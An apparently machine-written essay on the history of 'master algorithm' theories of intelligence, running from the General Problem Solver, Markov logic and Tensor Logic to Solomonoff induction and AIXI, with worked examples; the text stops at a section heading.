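# Master-algorithm theories of intelligence: the historical record

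## What a master-algorithm theory claims and how it can be tested

A master-algorithm theory is a claim that one compact principle accounts for general intelligence. Proposed principles include a rule for predicting data, a circuit that repeats across the brain's cortex, and the pursuit of reward. The name comes from *The Master Algorithm*, a 2015 popular book by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015) quotes the book's central hypothesis that all knowledge, including knowledge nobody has yet, "can be derived from data by a single, universal learning algorithm".

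The field he wanted to unify was a divided one. Domingos, in *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, listed five schools. Symbolists reason backwards from facts to the rules that would explain them, connectionists train neural networks, evolutionaries breed programs, Bayesians update probabilities, and analogizers match new cases to old ones. Each method answers a different problem, and Domingos wanted one algorithm for all five. (His own candidate joined logic to probability.)

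In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen asked the more guarded question of whether a simple set of principles can explain intelligence. He granted that human thought looks too varied for that, but so did the motions of the sky in the sixteenth century, before Newton's law of gravitation explained planets, comets and tides alike. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky held instead that the brain is a collection of separate mechanisms, which evolution added for separate reasons: "The trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen sided with simplicity, mainly because he thought optimists try more things.

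### Neural networks and how they learn

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and sends the result to the next layer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

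Training usually begins with random weights. A program feeds the network an example and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Backpropagation efficiently calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the network can do the task, although nobody wrote instructions for doing it. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes training as a search through possible models for one that performs well on the training data.

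A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first goes through this process on text, in a stage called pretraining. The network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a large body of writing. The text supplies the right answers, so no one has to label anything. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Scaled deep learning means training large networks by gradient descent with large amounts of data and computing power. Its gains follow fairly regular curves known as scaling laws.

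### Three levels at which a principle can be "the one"

Ernest Davis reviewed Domingos's book in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015) and found the case for its central hypothesis incoherent. He complained that words such as "single", "universal" and "algorithm" change meaning from one argument to the next. For example, Domingos cites the uniform structure of the cortex as evidence but would also accept a master algorithm that polls several very different algorithms and combines their votes. Davis replied that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against a master algorithm of that kind.

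A master-algorithm theory should make clear whether its single principle is an objective, a procedure or a mechanism. On the objective level, the principle is what an intelligent system optimises. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), for example, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of offspring. On the procedure level, the principle is how a system learns or searches, as gradient descent is for both image classifiers and chatbots. On the mechanism level, the principle is one compact mechanism that the mind runs on after all its learning, as in the old conjecture that the neocortex consists of many copies of one standard circuit.

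A theory can be right about the objective and wrong about the mechanism, because a single objective does not guarantee a single mechanism. Evolution, for example, has one objective, but it has produced spiders that hunt from birth and closely related species of deer mice that dig quite different burrows. Zador reports that the mice dig in the style of their biological parents even when foster mothers of the other species raise them.

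Neural networks show the same gap between procedure and mechanism. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that those lines are easy to understand, but that people understand little about the weights that training produces. The code also leaves out the data, which *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls an "undeniably non-compact" component of deep learning.

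Nielsen doubted that a program of up to a thousand lines would ever implement artificial intelligence. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* has since implemented the full algorithm for training and running a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he wrote. The script itself trains only a toy model with 4,192 parameters, which invents plausible names. But if today's large models count as intelligent, Nielsen's doubt seems mistaken about the learning procedure, though sound about the trained model, which consists of billions of numbers.

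A principle can also be right as an ideal but useless as a procedure, as with universal induction, which predicts by weighing every program that could have produced the data. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend it as the formal optimum for a predictor with unlimited computation but grant that no computer can carry it out.

### The argument from the genome

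Probably the best general reason to expect a compact algorithm is that people grow from a small amount of DNA. Nielsen's version of this argument uses the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes, which is about 125 million base pairs, the letters of DNA, on the figures he used. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits, for a total of 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of that concerns the brain. Nielsen assumed half for the sake of argument, which leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English, or 30 King James Bibles.

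He then estimated that describing the finished brain, at ten numbers for each of its 100 trillion connections, would take about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times more. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections. It has to hold something more like a broad architecture and some basic principles, which are enough to produce an intelligent adult, given food and a reasonable childhood.

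The comparison with chimpanzees is the weak step. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not line up one to one with another ape's. Nielsen had used a difference of about 4 per cent. Much of the additional difference is in repetitive or structurally variable stretches, and it is unclear how much of it matters to brains. Nielsen conceded that the key to intelligence might be something humans and chimpanzees share.

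Neither problem matters much if one sets aside the comparison with chimpanzees and counts the whole genome, as Zador did. Its three billion letters can hold no more than about a gigabyte. Specifying the target of one connection among 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so specifying 100 trillion connections takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is several hundred thousand times more than the genome could hold, even if every letter encoded wiring.

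This calculation limits only what DNA contributes to a newborn brain, not what decades of experience add to the adult mind. Inheritance also includes more than DNA. *Biophysics and systems biology* argues that DNA sequences alone are not a complete program, because they function only inside an organism, beginning with a fertilised egg, and much of the logic lies in the rest of that organism. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, liken the genome to a compressed model that development decodes. The decoder also contains information, which a count of DNA letters leaves out.

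A small genome also need not contain a general learner, which seems to me the most serious gap for a master-algorithm theory.

Zador's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Nielsen's. He argued that most animal behaviour is innate, so the genome mainly encodes wiring for particular abilities, and animals build on that wiring to learn particular things fast.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a model of this. They trained a network of about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Alongside it they trained a "genome" network of about 2,000 weights, whose only job was to take the labels of two units in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. A large network built from this genome read 94 per cent of digits correctly before any training of its own, against 98 per cent for a fully trained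 network and 10 per cent for chance. When the task changed to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. The compact code held a skill at reading digits and no general knack for learning. (The result was not uniform: in a second experiment, early layers compressed after training on colour photographs did speed up learning on house numbers.)

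The genome argument is therefore decent evidence that the mechanism behind intelligence is compact, but hardly any evidence that it is a single algorithm. Even 125 million bits could encode a great many separate tricks of the kind Minsky had in mind.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The standard argument against any master algorithm is based on the no-free-lunch theorems, the first of which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. According to these theorems, every learning algorithm does equally well on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all logically possible problems, so none does better than guessing.

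In a small example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, about 15 quintillion for each. One of them is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with the arithmetic wrapping round at 19, which turns 0 into 9. Anyone who treats every rule as equally likely therefore learns nothing about 0 from the data.

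Past experience does not help, because learning which rules tend to occur is itself a learning problem to which the same count applies. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures. Each is wired to compute one rule and survives the day only if it gets that day's number right. After three days, all the survivors handle 4, 8 and 11 correctly. If the original population contained every rule in equal numbers, each survivor's chance of surviving the fourth day is still one in 19.

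Critics of general intelligence rely on this result. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from it that general learning can be defined only relative to a chosen distribution of tasks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) add that humans are specialists too, but that their own blind spots keep them from noticing. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's co-authors, had already said on a podcast that general intelligence is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a response from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that an architecture can still be general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under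 real limits on time and memory, people can manage only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

An algorithm can do well on only a small fraction of all possible problems, but most master-algorithm theories need no more than that, because real-world problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) traces this limit to the assumption that problems are drawn evenly, which makes training data worthless as evidence. Data drawn that way have almost no structure. A random string of bits has at most a 1 in 512 chance of having a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

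Real data are different, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that neural networks are well suited to them. The networks could compress the labels of most of the real datasets tested. Networks designed for images also generalised well on tables of figures, such as records of airline delays, that the researchers had rearranged into pictures. Language models gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before training. The researchers also note that a single architecture, the transformer, now handles tasks that each once had their own hand-built method.

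In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) notes that he never claimed all problems are equally likely in the real world, and that showing they are not does not support any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well only if its built-in preferences fit the problems it meets, and with a bad fit it can do worse than chance. A defender of a master algorithm therefore has to name the regularity in the world that the algorithm exploits. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence of this kind for favoring short descriptions. The theorem rules out a master algorithm that is universal in the literal sense of covering every conceivable problem, but it leaves open whether one learner could suit the world people live in.

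### Three questions for every theory

Domingos told Inverse, in *Master algorithm is the future of machine learning*, that "we're only going to find out if I'm right by trying". Researchers have tried several rival principles over several decades, and three questions help judge how each attempt went.

A master-algorithm theory is testable only if its proponents state it so that it could fail. Domingos's hypothesis is hard to refute, because if one algorithm fails, another might still succeed. A testable version specifies the principle, the level at which it is supposed to hold, and a result that would count against it. If the principle is a mathematical theorem, the claim to test is that brains or machines work that way, not the theorem itself.

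One test of a master-algorithm theory is how systems built directly on it compared with scaled deep learning. This test matters most for procedure-level theories, which amount to advice on how to build an intelligent machine. It is imperfect because deep learning has had far more money and computing power than most of its rivals, and because a principle can be correct about what intelligent systems optimise even if a poor implementation of it performs worse.

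One way to test a master-algorithm theory is to ask whether deep learning ended up using its principle anyway. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, an ideal method that no computer can run. But a sympathetic reader can describe almost any successful learner as an approximation to almost any ideal, so a resemblance noticed afterwards is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if engineers took the method from the theory, or if the theory predicted something about trained networks that nobody had yet observed.

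## Symbolic candidates: the General Problem Solver and Markov logic

The oldest candidates for a single principle of intelligence come from symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and reasons by applying rules to them. Around 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program they described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). They wanted to separate general problem solving from facts about any particular kind of problem. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Newell and Simon traced many of the program's basic mechanisms to transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked.

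### Means-ends analysis

The main method in GPS is means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation cannot be applied yet, the program sets a subgoal of changing the situation so that it can be, and works on that subgoal in the same way.

The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a run on a small logic puzzle. The task is to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using a fixed list of rewriting rules.

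1. The two halves of the expression are in the wrong order. One rule swaps the sides of an "and", which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left half still has an "if" where the goal has an "or". GPS tries a rule that exchanges "or" and "and", but the rule does not fit an "if". To use it, GPS would first have to get rid of the "if", which was the problem in the first place. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than the one above it.
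3. Another rule rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q". The expression is now "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only P and Q are out of order. The swapping rule fixes that, the two expressions are identical, and the program stops.

Everything specific to logic is in the rules and in the information about which rule reduces which difference, so a programmer could replace these and apply the same procedure to another subject. One early version came with two subjects, logic and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. A History of AI adds the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, but concludes that GPS "couldn't handle general problems". GPS needed a goal and a set of differences that somebody could state exactly.

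Somebody also had to choose how to describe the problem, and that choice can be much of the difficulty. Saul Amarel analysed how different formulations of the missionaries puzzle affect the efficiency of a mechanical solver. In Newell and Simon's own example, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try arrangements almost endlessly. The dominoes cannot cover the board, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon did not know how a program might find that view of the board, and they called the whole subject "largely unexplored territory".

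### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1975 lecture, published in 1976, they also proposed a broader claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object in the world or for a process that the machine can carry out. The hypothesis is that such a machine has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, humans included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

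This moved the theory from the procedure level to the mechanism level. Means-ends analysis is one way to search, whereas the hypothesis concerns what a mind is made of. Newell and Simon added a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. Such a system generates expressions and modifies them, guided by rules of thumb, until one passes a test. On this account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates.

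Newell and Simon would probably have rejected the label "master-algorithm theorists". They wrote that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that explains life, and they compared their hypothesis to the doctrine that living things consist of cells. Both indicate what kind of thing researchers should look for but leave most of the details open.

### The turn to knowledge

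The general methods ran into trouble with search. If every step offers ten choices, a six-step solution is one of a million sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis and its relatives "weak methods", meaning methods for a program that lacks the knowledge to avoid searching. Later planning programs such as STRIPS and Soar, which *Problem Solving* places in the same line of research, were also based on states and operators.

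DENDRAL, one of the few programs that performed at an expert's level by 1975, used chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of molecules. Research on chess also suggested that experts rely on what they know. A chess program might examine a million branches before a move, while a grandmaster seldom considers more than a hundred. Newell and Simon estimated that a master has to recognise around 50,000 board patterns, and concluded that a program would probably need very large stores of knowledge to match a human expert.

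Their conclusion that brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess held up less well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching faster. Richard Sutton later used this case in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* to argue against building human knowledge into programs.

Researchers at the time concluded that programs needed more knowledge, and they began writing it in by hand. In an interview, Patel's *Why the Future of Machine Learning Is a Master Algorithm*, Domingos called hand-coding knowledge "too expensive, slow, and brittle". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued over how far hand-built knowledge could go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, describes a deeper problem. A program may contain the statement that every cat is a mammal, but it would run just as well if "cat" were g0537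 and "mammal" were g0083. Its symbols have meaning only through their relations to other symbols, and usually a human user connects them to actual cats.

Minsky drew a more radical conclusion in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he described the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, one agent starts the tower, another adds to it and another determines when to stop. The adding agent relies on others that find, grasp and place a block. Minsky thought intelligence comes from the variety of such parts and the ways they manage one another.

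His view is the opposite of a master-algorithm theory at the mechanism level. The knowledge-heavy programs fit it fairly well, since each needed its own body of rules. But the view is hard to test, because almost any complicated system looks like a society if divided finely enough. It also allows for a master algorithm at the procedure level, because a single learning method could in principle produce all the agents.

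### Domingos's five schools

Domingos pursued that possibility. If writing knowledge by hand takes too much work, a program should learn it. He thought each of his five schools had mistaken a partial solution for the whole. The table follows his slides and briefly explains each method.

| School | Problem it solves | Candidate algorithm | How the candidate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Composing knowledge | Inverse deduction | Finds the missing rule that would make an observation follow from known facts |
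| Connectionists | Assigning credit and blame | Backpropagation | Calculates how each weight contributed to an error |
| Evolutionaries | Discovering structure | Genetic programming | Mutates and recombines programs and keeps the better ones |
| Bayesians | Uncertainty | Probabilistic inference | Revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives |
| Analogizers | Similarity | Kernel machines | Judges a new case by its weighted similarity to stored examples |

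Inverse deduction is the least familiar of these. Deduction goes from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". Inverse deduction starts with "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal" and looks for the rule that links them.

Domingos proposed a unifier that would express knowledge as weighted logical formulas and score them by their probability given the data. Genetic programming would discover the formulas and backpropagation would set the weights. Kernel machines had no obvious part in this proposal, and he told his audience that much remained to be done.

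### Markov logic

The weighted formulas come from Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*. In ordinary logic a rule is all or nothing, so one lifelong smoker without cancer refutes "everyone who smokes gets cancer". Markov logic attaches a weight to each rule. A world that breaks the rule becomes less probable but remains possible, and a larger weight makes the drop in probability larger. The formula is

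P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> n<sub>i</sub>(x))

Here x is a possible world, a complete list of what is true and what is false. w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of rule i, and n<sub>i</sub>(x) is the number of ways of filling in the rule's variables that make the rule true in x. Z is the sum of the exponential term over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

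Suppose Anna and Bob are friends, and the only rule is "if x and y are friends, then x smokes exactly when y smokes", with a weight of 1. Both x and y can be Anna or Bob, so the rule has four instances. The two that compare a person with themselves are always true. The other two are true only if Anna and Bob both smoke or neither does.

| Possible world | True instances, n | exp(n) | Probability |
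|---|---|---|---|
| Both smoke | 4 | 54.6 | 0.44 |
| Neither smokes | 4 | 54.6 | 0.44 |
| Only Anna smokes | 2 | 7.4 | 0.06 |
| Only Bob smokes | 2 | 7.4 | 0.06 |

Z is 124. Without any information about Anna, the probability that Bob smokes is 0.5. If Anna smokes, only the first and third worlds remain possible, and the probability rises to 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or 0.88. With a weight of zero, it would stay at 0.5. As the weight grows, the probability approaches 1, and in the limit Markov logic becomes ordinary logic.

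Z becomes hard to compute as the number of possible worlds grows. The table is short because the example fixes who is friends with whom. If the friendships are also unknown, two people give 64 possible worlds (two facts about smoking and four about friendship, since the formula also asks whether each person is their own friend). Ten people give 110 facts and about 10<sup>33</sup> worlds. Some problems have a structure that allows shortcuts, but in general computing an exact answer is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

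Richardson and Domingos therefore estimated probabilities by sampling. Their program moves at random from world to world, visiting the probable ones more often, and considers only the part of the problem relevant to the question. Later methods treat interchangeable people as a group, so in favourable cases a question about millions of people takes no more computation than one about hundreds. But facts about individuals make people less interchangeable, and most real data consist of such facts.

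Learning the weights takes even more computation. To adjust a weight, a program compares how often the rule holds in the data with how often it would hold under the current model, and calculating the second figure requires inference again. Richardson and Domingos avoided this with an approximation that scores each fact given all the others. It is much faster, but it can do badly when an answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

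Researchers nevertheless used Markov logic for many tasks, including labelling web pages, predicting protein functions, and guessing which professor advised which student. One system sorted millions of statements extracted from text into thousands of concepts and relations within a few hours, and another learned to translate sentences into logical form without labelled examples. Some of these programs were among the best of their time at their tasks. In each case, though, people chose the objects and relations, and often the rules too, so Markov logic worked more as a good language for specialists than as a general learner.

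### Fortnow's objection

In *The Master Algorithm*, a blog review of Domingos's book, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2016) doubted that a single master algorithm could exist. He observed that circuits, networks of simple logical gates, can represent the models of all five schools. A master algorithm would then have to find the smallest circuit that scores well on some measure of quality. This could be done efficiently if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But the same method would also break cryptography and factor large numbers. Fortnow wrote "Good luck with that" in response to Domingos's claim that an algorithm would have a good claim to the title if it learned to solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true.

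P versus NP is still open, so nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. The first commenter under the review gave a better answer, that a master algorithm only has to work on real data, not in the worst case or even the average case. Deep learning supports this, since gradient descent finds useful weights even though it does not look for the smallest network and has no general guarantee of finding the best weights.

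The reply weakens Domingos's position, because his hypothesis covered all knowledge. An algorithm that handles the problems people usually meet would achieve less than that, and acquiring some knowledge may require solving problems that are hard in the way Fortnow described.

### Tensor Logic

Domingos has since proposed a different unifier. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, concedes that the cost of inference hinders Markov logic and offers a programming language with only one kind of statement, the tensor equation. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. A relation such as "is a parent of" can be a grid too, with a 1 for each pair of people that it holds between and a 0 everywhere else. The rule "x is the aunt of z if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z" then becomes

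Aunt<sub>xz</sub> = H(Σ<sub>y</sub> Sister<sub>xy</sub> Parent<sub>yz</sub>)

The equation multiplies two entries for each candidate y, and the product is 1 only if both relations hold. H turns any positive total of these products into 1. A layer of a neural network does the same kind of calculation, with real numbers in place of ones and zeros. Domingos writes a whole transformer in about a dozen such equations.

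In the version submitted to a journal, Domingos (2026) explains that Markov logic joined logic to probability, while Tensor Logic joins logic to embeddings, the lists of numbers neural networks use to represent things. Similar objects have similar embeddings, so a conclusion about one carries over in part to the other. A setting called temperature controls how much carries over. At zero the program only deduces, and at higher settings it relies increasingly on analogy. Domingos expects this to make reasoning immune to hallucination at low temperatures, but the 2025 paper contains no experiments.

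In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) first gave the program 1,727 parent-child links among people in the Bible and a rule for ancestry. After 74 rounds of matrix multiplication, it had found all 33,945 ancestor relationships, and their checks found no errors. This confirms that the translation of the rule into matrix operations works, though this already followed from the algebra.

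Shah and Zadrozny next trained embeddings on which city is the capital of which country and which region each country belongs to. The program then gave the right region for all seven capitals they report, although it had never seen a capital paired with a region. The hardest test used FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about 14,541 entities. A program has to rank candidates for a missing entry, and it scores 1 when the right answer comes first, one half when it comes second, and so on. Tensor Logic averaged 0.307, compared with 0.478 for the best current method and about 0.29 for TransE, an older, simpler method. Shah and Zadrozny were testing whether the construction works, not trying to set a record, but the result is not evidence that unifying logic and networks makes a better learner.

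Tensor Logic is also limited in what it can express exactly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) agree that it performs exact deduction at zero temperature, but they find it equivalent only to Datalog, a restricted logic language, and not to the fuller language Prolog. A grid of fixed size also has no row for a person added after it was built, so new individuals require extra machinery.

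An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence was much harsher and found nothing new in the paper. The reviewer's list of earlier work, which an AI system compiled, includes TensorLog, a 2016 system that turned Datalog rules into matrix products. If the reviewer is right, the central idea has been around for a decade without leading to a general learner.

Tensor Logic also gives up more of Domingos's original ambition than its name suggests. Its programs learn by gradient descent, the connectionists' method, and it unifies only the notation for the finished model.

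### Symbolic theories after deep learning

Newell and Simon framed their hypothesis as falsifiable and said so explicitly. Its "sufficient" half is hard to refute, since a larger symbol system might always succeed where smaller ones failed. The "necessary" half now looks doubtful, because language models do a wide range of intellectual work and nobody designed them as symbol systems. A defender could point out that they run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems, but on that reading the hypothesis excludes almost nothing. It would be more interesting if training turned out to build something like symbols inside the network, but the success of deep learning does not by itself show whether it does.

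GPS and Markov logic were both clearly worse guides to building an intelligent machine than scaled deep learning. Neither produced a system with anything like the breadth of a language model. They had much less money and computing power behind them, but more money would not have removed the main obstacles. The number of paths or possible worlds grows exponentially, and people still had to supply the symbols.

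A chatbot that breaks a task into subgoals is weak evidence for GPS, even though this resembles means-ends analysis. The chatbot learned from text by people who do the same, and Newell and Simon also took the method from people.

Automated mathematics is a better case, because engineers took a component directly from the symbolic tradition. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and language models now write proofs in it. The proof is a symbolic expression, and the checker applies fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. It does not check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. This approach keeps Newell and Simon's division of a problem into a generator and a test, and the test is still symbolic. But the generator is now a neural network trained by gradient descent, whereas GPS used rules and differences that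 a programmer supplied. That is a large departure from their theory, because Newell and Simon had located intelligence in the generator's side of the work, in "making wise choices of what to do next".

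## Universal induction and the AIXI agent

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation and gives shorter programs more weight. GPS and Markov logic, by contrast, depended on people to supply the symbols and many of the rules. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards to universal induction to produce AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Universal induction and AIXI can each be written as a single formula, which makes them unusually exact for master-algorithm theories. No computer can run either, so practical evidence has to come from approximations.

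### Solomonoff's predictor

The task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones. The construction starts with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and prints output that it cannot erase. Chedid (2026) sets out the construction in detail in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*.

Suppose a fair coin decides every bit of the program. A particular program of length ℓ then comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and an 11-bit program half of that. The weight of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

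M(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

The sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print x, counting only the bits the machine reads before it finishes printing x. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

For example, suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs matter. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 32/33, about 97 per cent. The scheme learns only by dropping programs that got something wrong, so if a 1 arrives instead, it drops the first program and uses the second for later predictions.

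### The guarantee and its price

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million repetitions of 01 has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings, however, cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. For a process that generates data, even one that involves chance, the complexity K is the length of the shortest program that computes the process's probabilities.

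Suppose the data come from a process μ with complexity K. M includes μ with a weight of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, so M(x) is always at least about 2<sup>−K</sup> times the probability that μ gives to x. Taking logarithms gives a bound on code length, the number of bits it takes to record the data under a given predictor. Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about K bits more than μ itself, however long the sequence is.

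Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) prove a similar bound for the predictions themselves in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps, are at most K ln 2. For a process with K = 20, the total is at most about 14. Because this total stays finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors shrink towards zero.

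K depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. The difference is negligible for a long sequence but can outweigh everything else for a short one.

Nobody can compute M exactly because of the halting problem, which means that no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps might print x on the next step or run silently forever. Running more programs for longer can raise the estimate of x's weight, but nobody can know how much is still missing.

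### From prediction to action

AIXI extends this predictor to an agent that acts. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Write a(k) for the action at step k, r(k) for the reward, and e(k) for the observation and reward together. If the agent looks m steps ahead, its action at step t is

a(t) = arg max<sub>a(t)</sub> Σ<sub>e(t)</sub> … max<sub>a(t+m)</sub> Σ<sub>e(t+m)</sub> [r(t) + … + r(t+m)] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

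The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. Take one possible future, meaning a list of actions and of what the environment sends back. Find every program q that, given those actions, outputs everything the agent has seen so far followed by that future. Add up the weights of these programs.
2. Multiply the total by the reward the agent would collect in that future.
3. Starting at the last step and working back to the present, add up over everything the environment might send back, and pick the action with the highest sum.

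Step 1 is Solomonoff's predictor with actions as an extra input, and the other two steps are ordinary planning. AIXI therefore combines a claim about the objective, which is reward, with a claim about the procedure, which is universal induction plus exhaustive search. David Silver, one of Veness's co-authors, later defended the choice of reward in *Reward Is Enough*. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as a notion of optimality rather than an algorithm, which seems right, and the value of such a theory depends on what people can build from it.

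### The Monte Carlo approximation

The main attempt to approximate AIXI is the program in "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation", which the paper presents as the first computationally feasible one. The program replaces both halves of the AIXI formula, planning and prediction.

"A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" makes predictions with context tree weighting, a method from 1995, instead of considering all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. For instance, a tree might make 0 likely after 01 but 1 likely after 11. The method averages over all such trees up to a fixed depth and gives small trees more weight. This keeps Solomonoff's preference for simplicity but loses most of his generality, since the trees in these experiments used at most the previous 96 bits.

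The program plans by sampling possible futures. The largest test problem, a version of the arcade game Pacman, has 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, so an exhaustive search four steps ahead would cover about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> futures, even without counting rewards. The program instead used its learned model to simulate 500 futures per move and devoted more of them to the actions that looked promising.

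Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems whose rules it had to learn by trial and error. They included small mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a simplified poker with three cards. In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold (a reward of 10) and the other hides a tiger (a penalty of 100). Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the indicated door after listening once has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. After two reports that agree, the expected reward is about +6.7, so a good agent has to learn to listen more than once before opening a door.

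Another problem was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent's rock wins, and then play paper. This scores an average of 0.25 a round, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The agent can find this strategy only by planning to lose some rounds.

The researchers scored each agent by its average reward over 5,000 steps and compared theirs with two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. They called their results encouraging. Their agent needed a schedule of random actions during learning, which AIXI does not have. In theory, AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the reward it gives up, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead misses most of that value.

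This is modest evidence for a master algorithm. The program is a single learner that needed little adjustment between quite different games, as the theory requires. But the games were tiny, and both components existed before anybody used them to approximate AIXI. Deep learning soon went much further with a cruder method. By 2015, a neural network from DeepMind had learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images.

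### Bad universal priors
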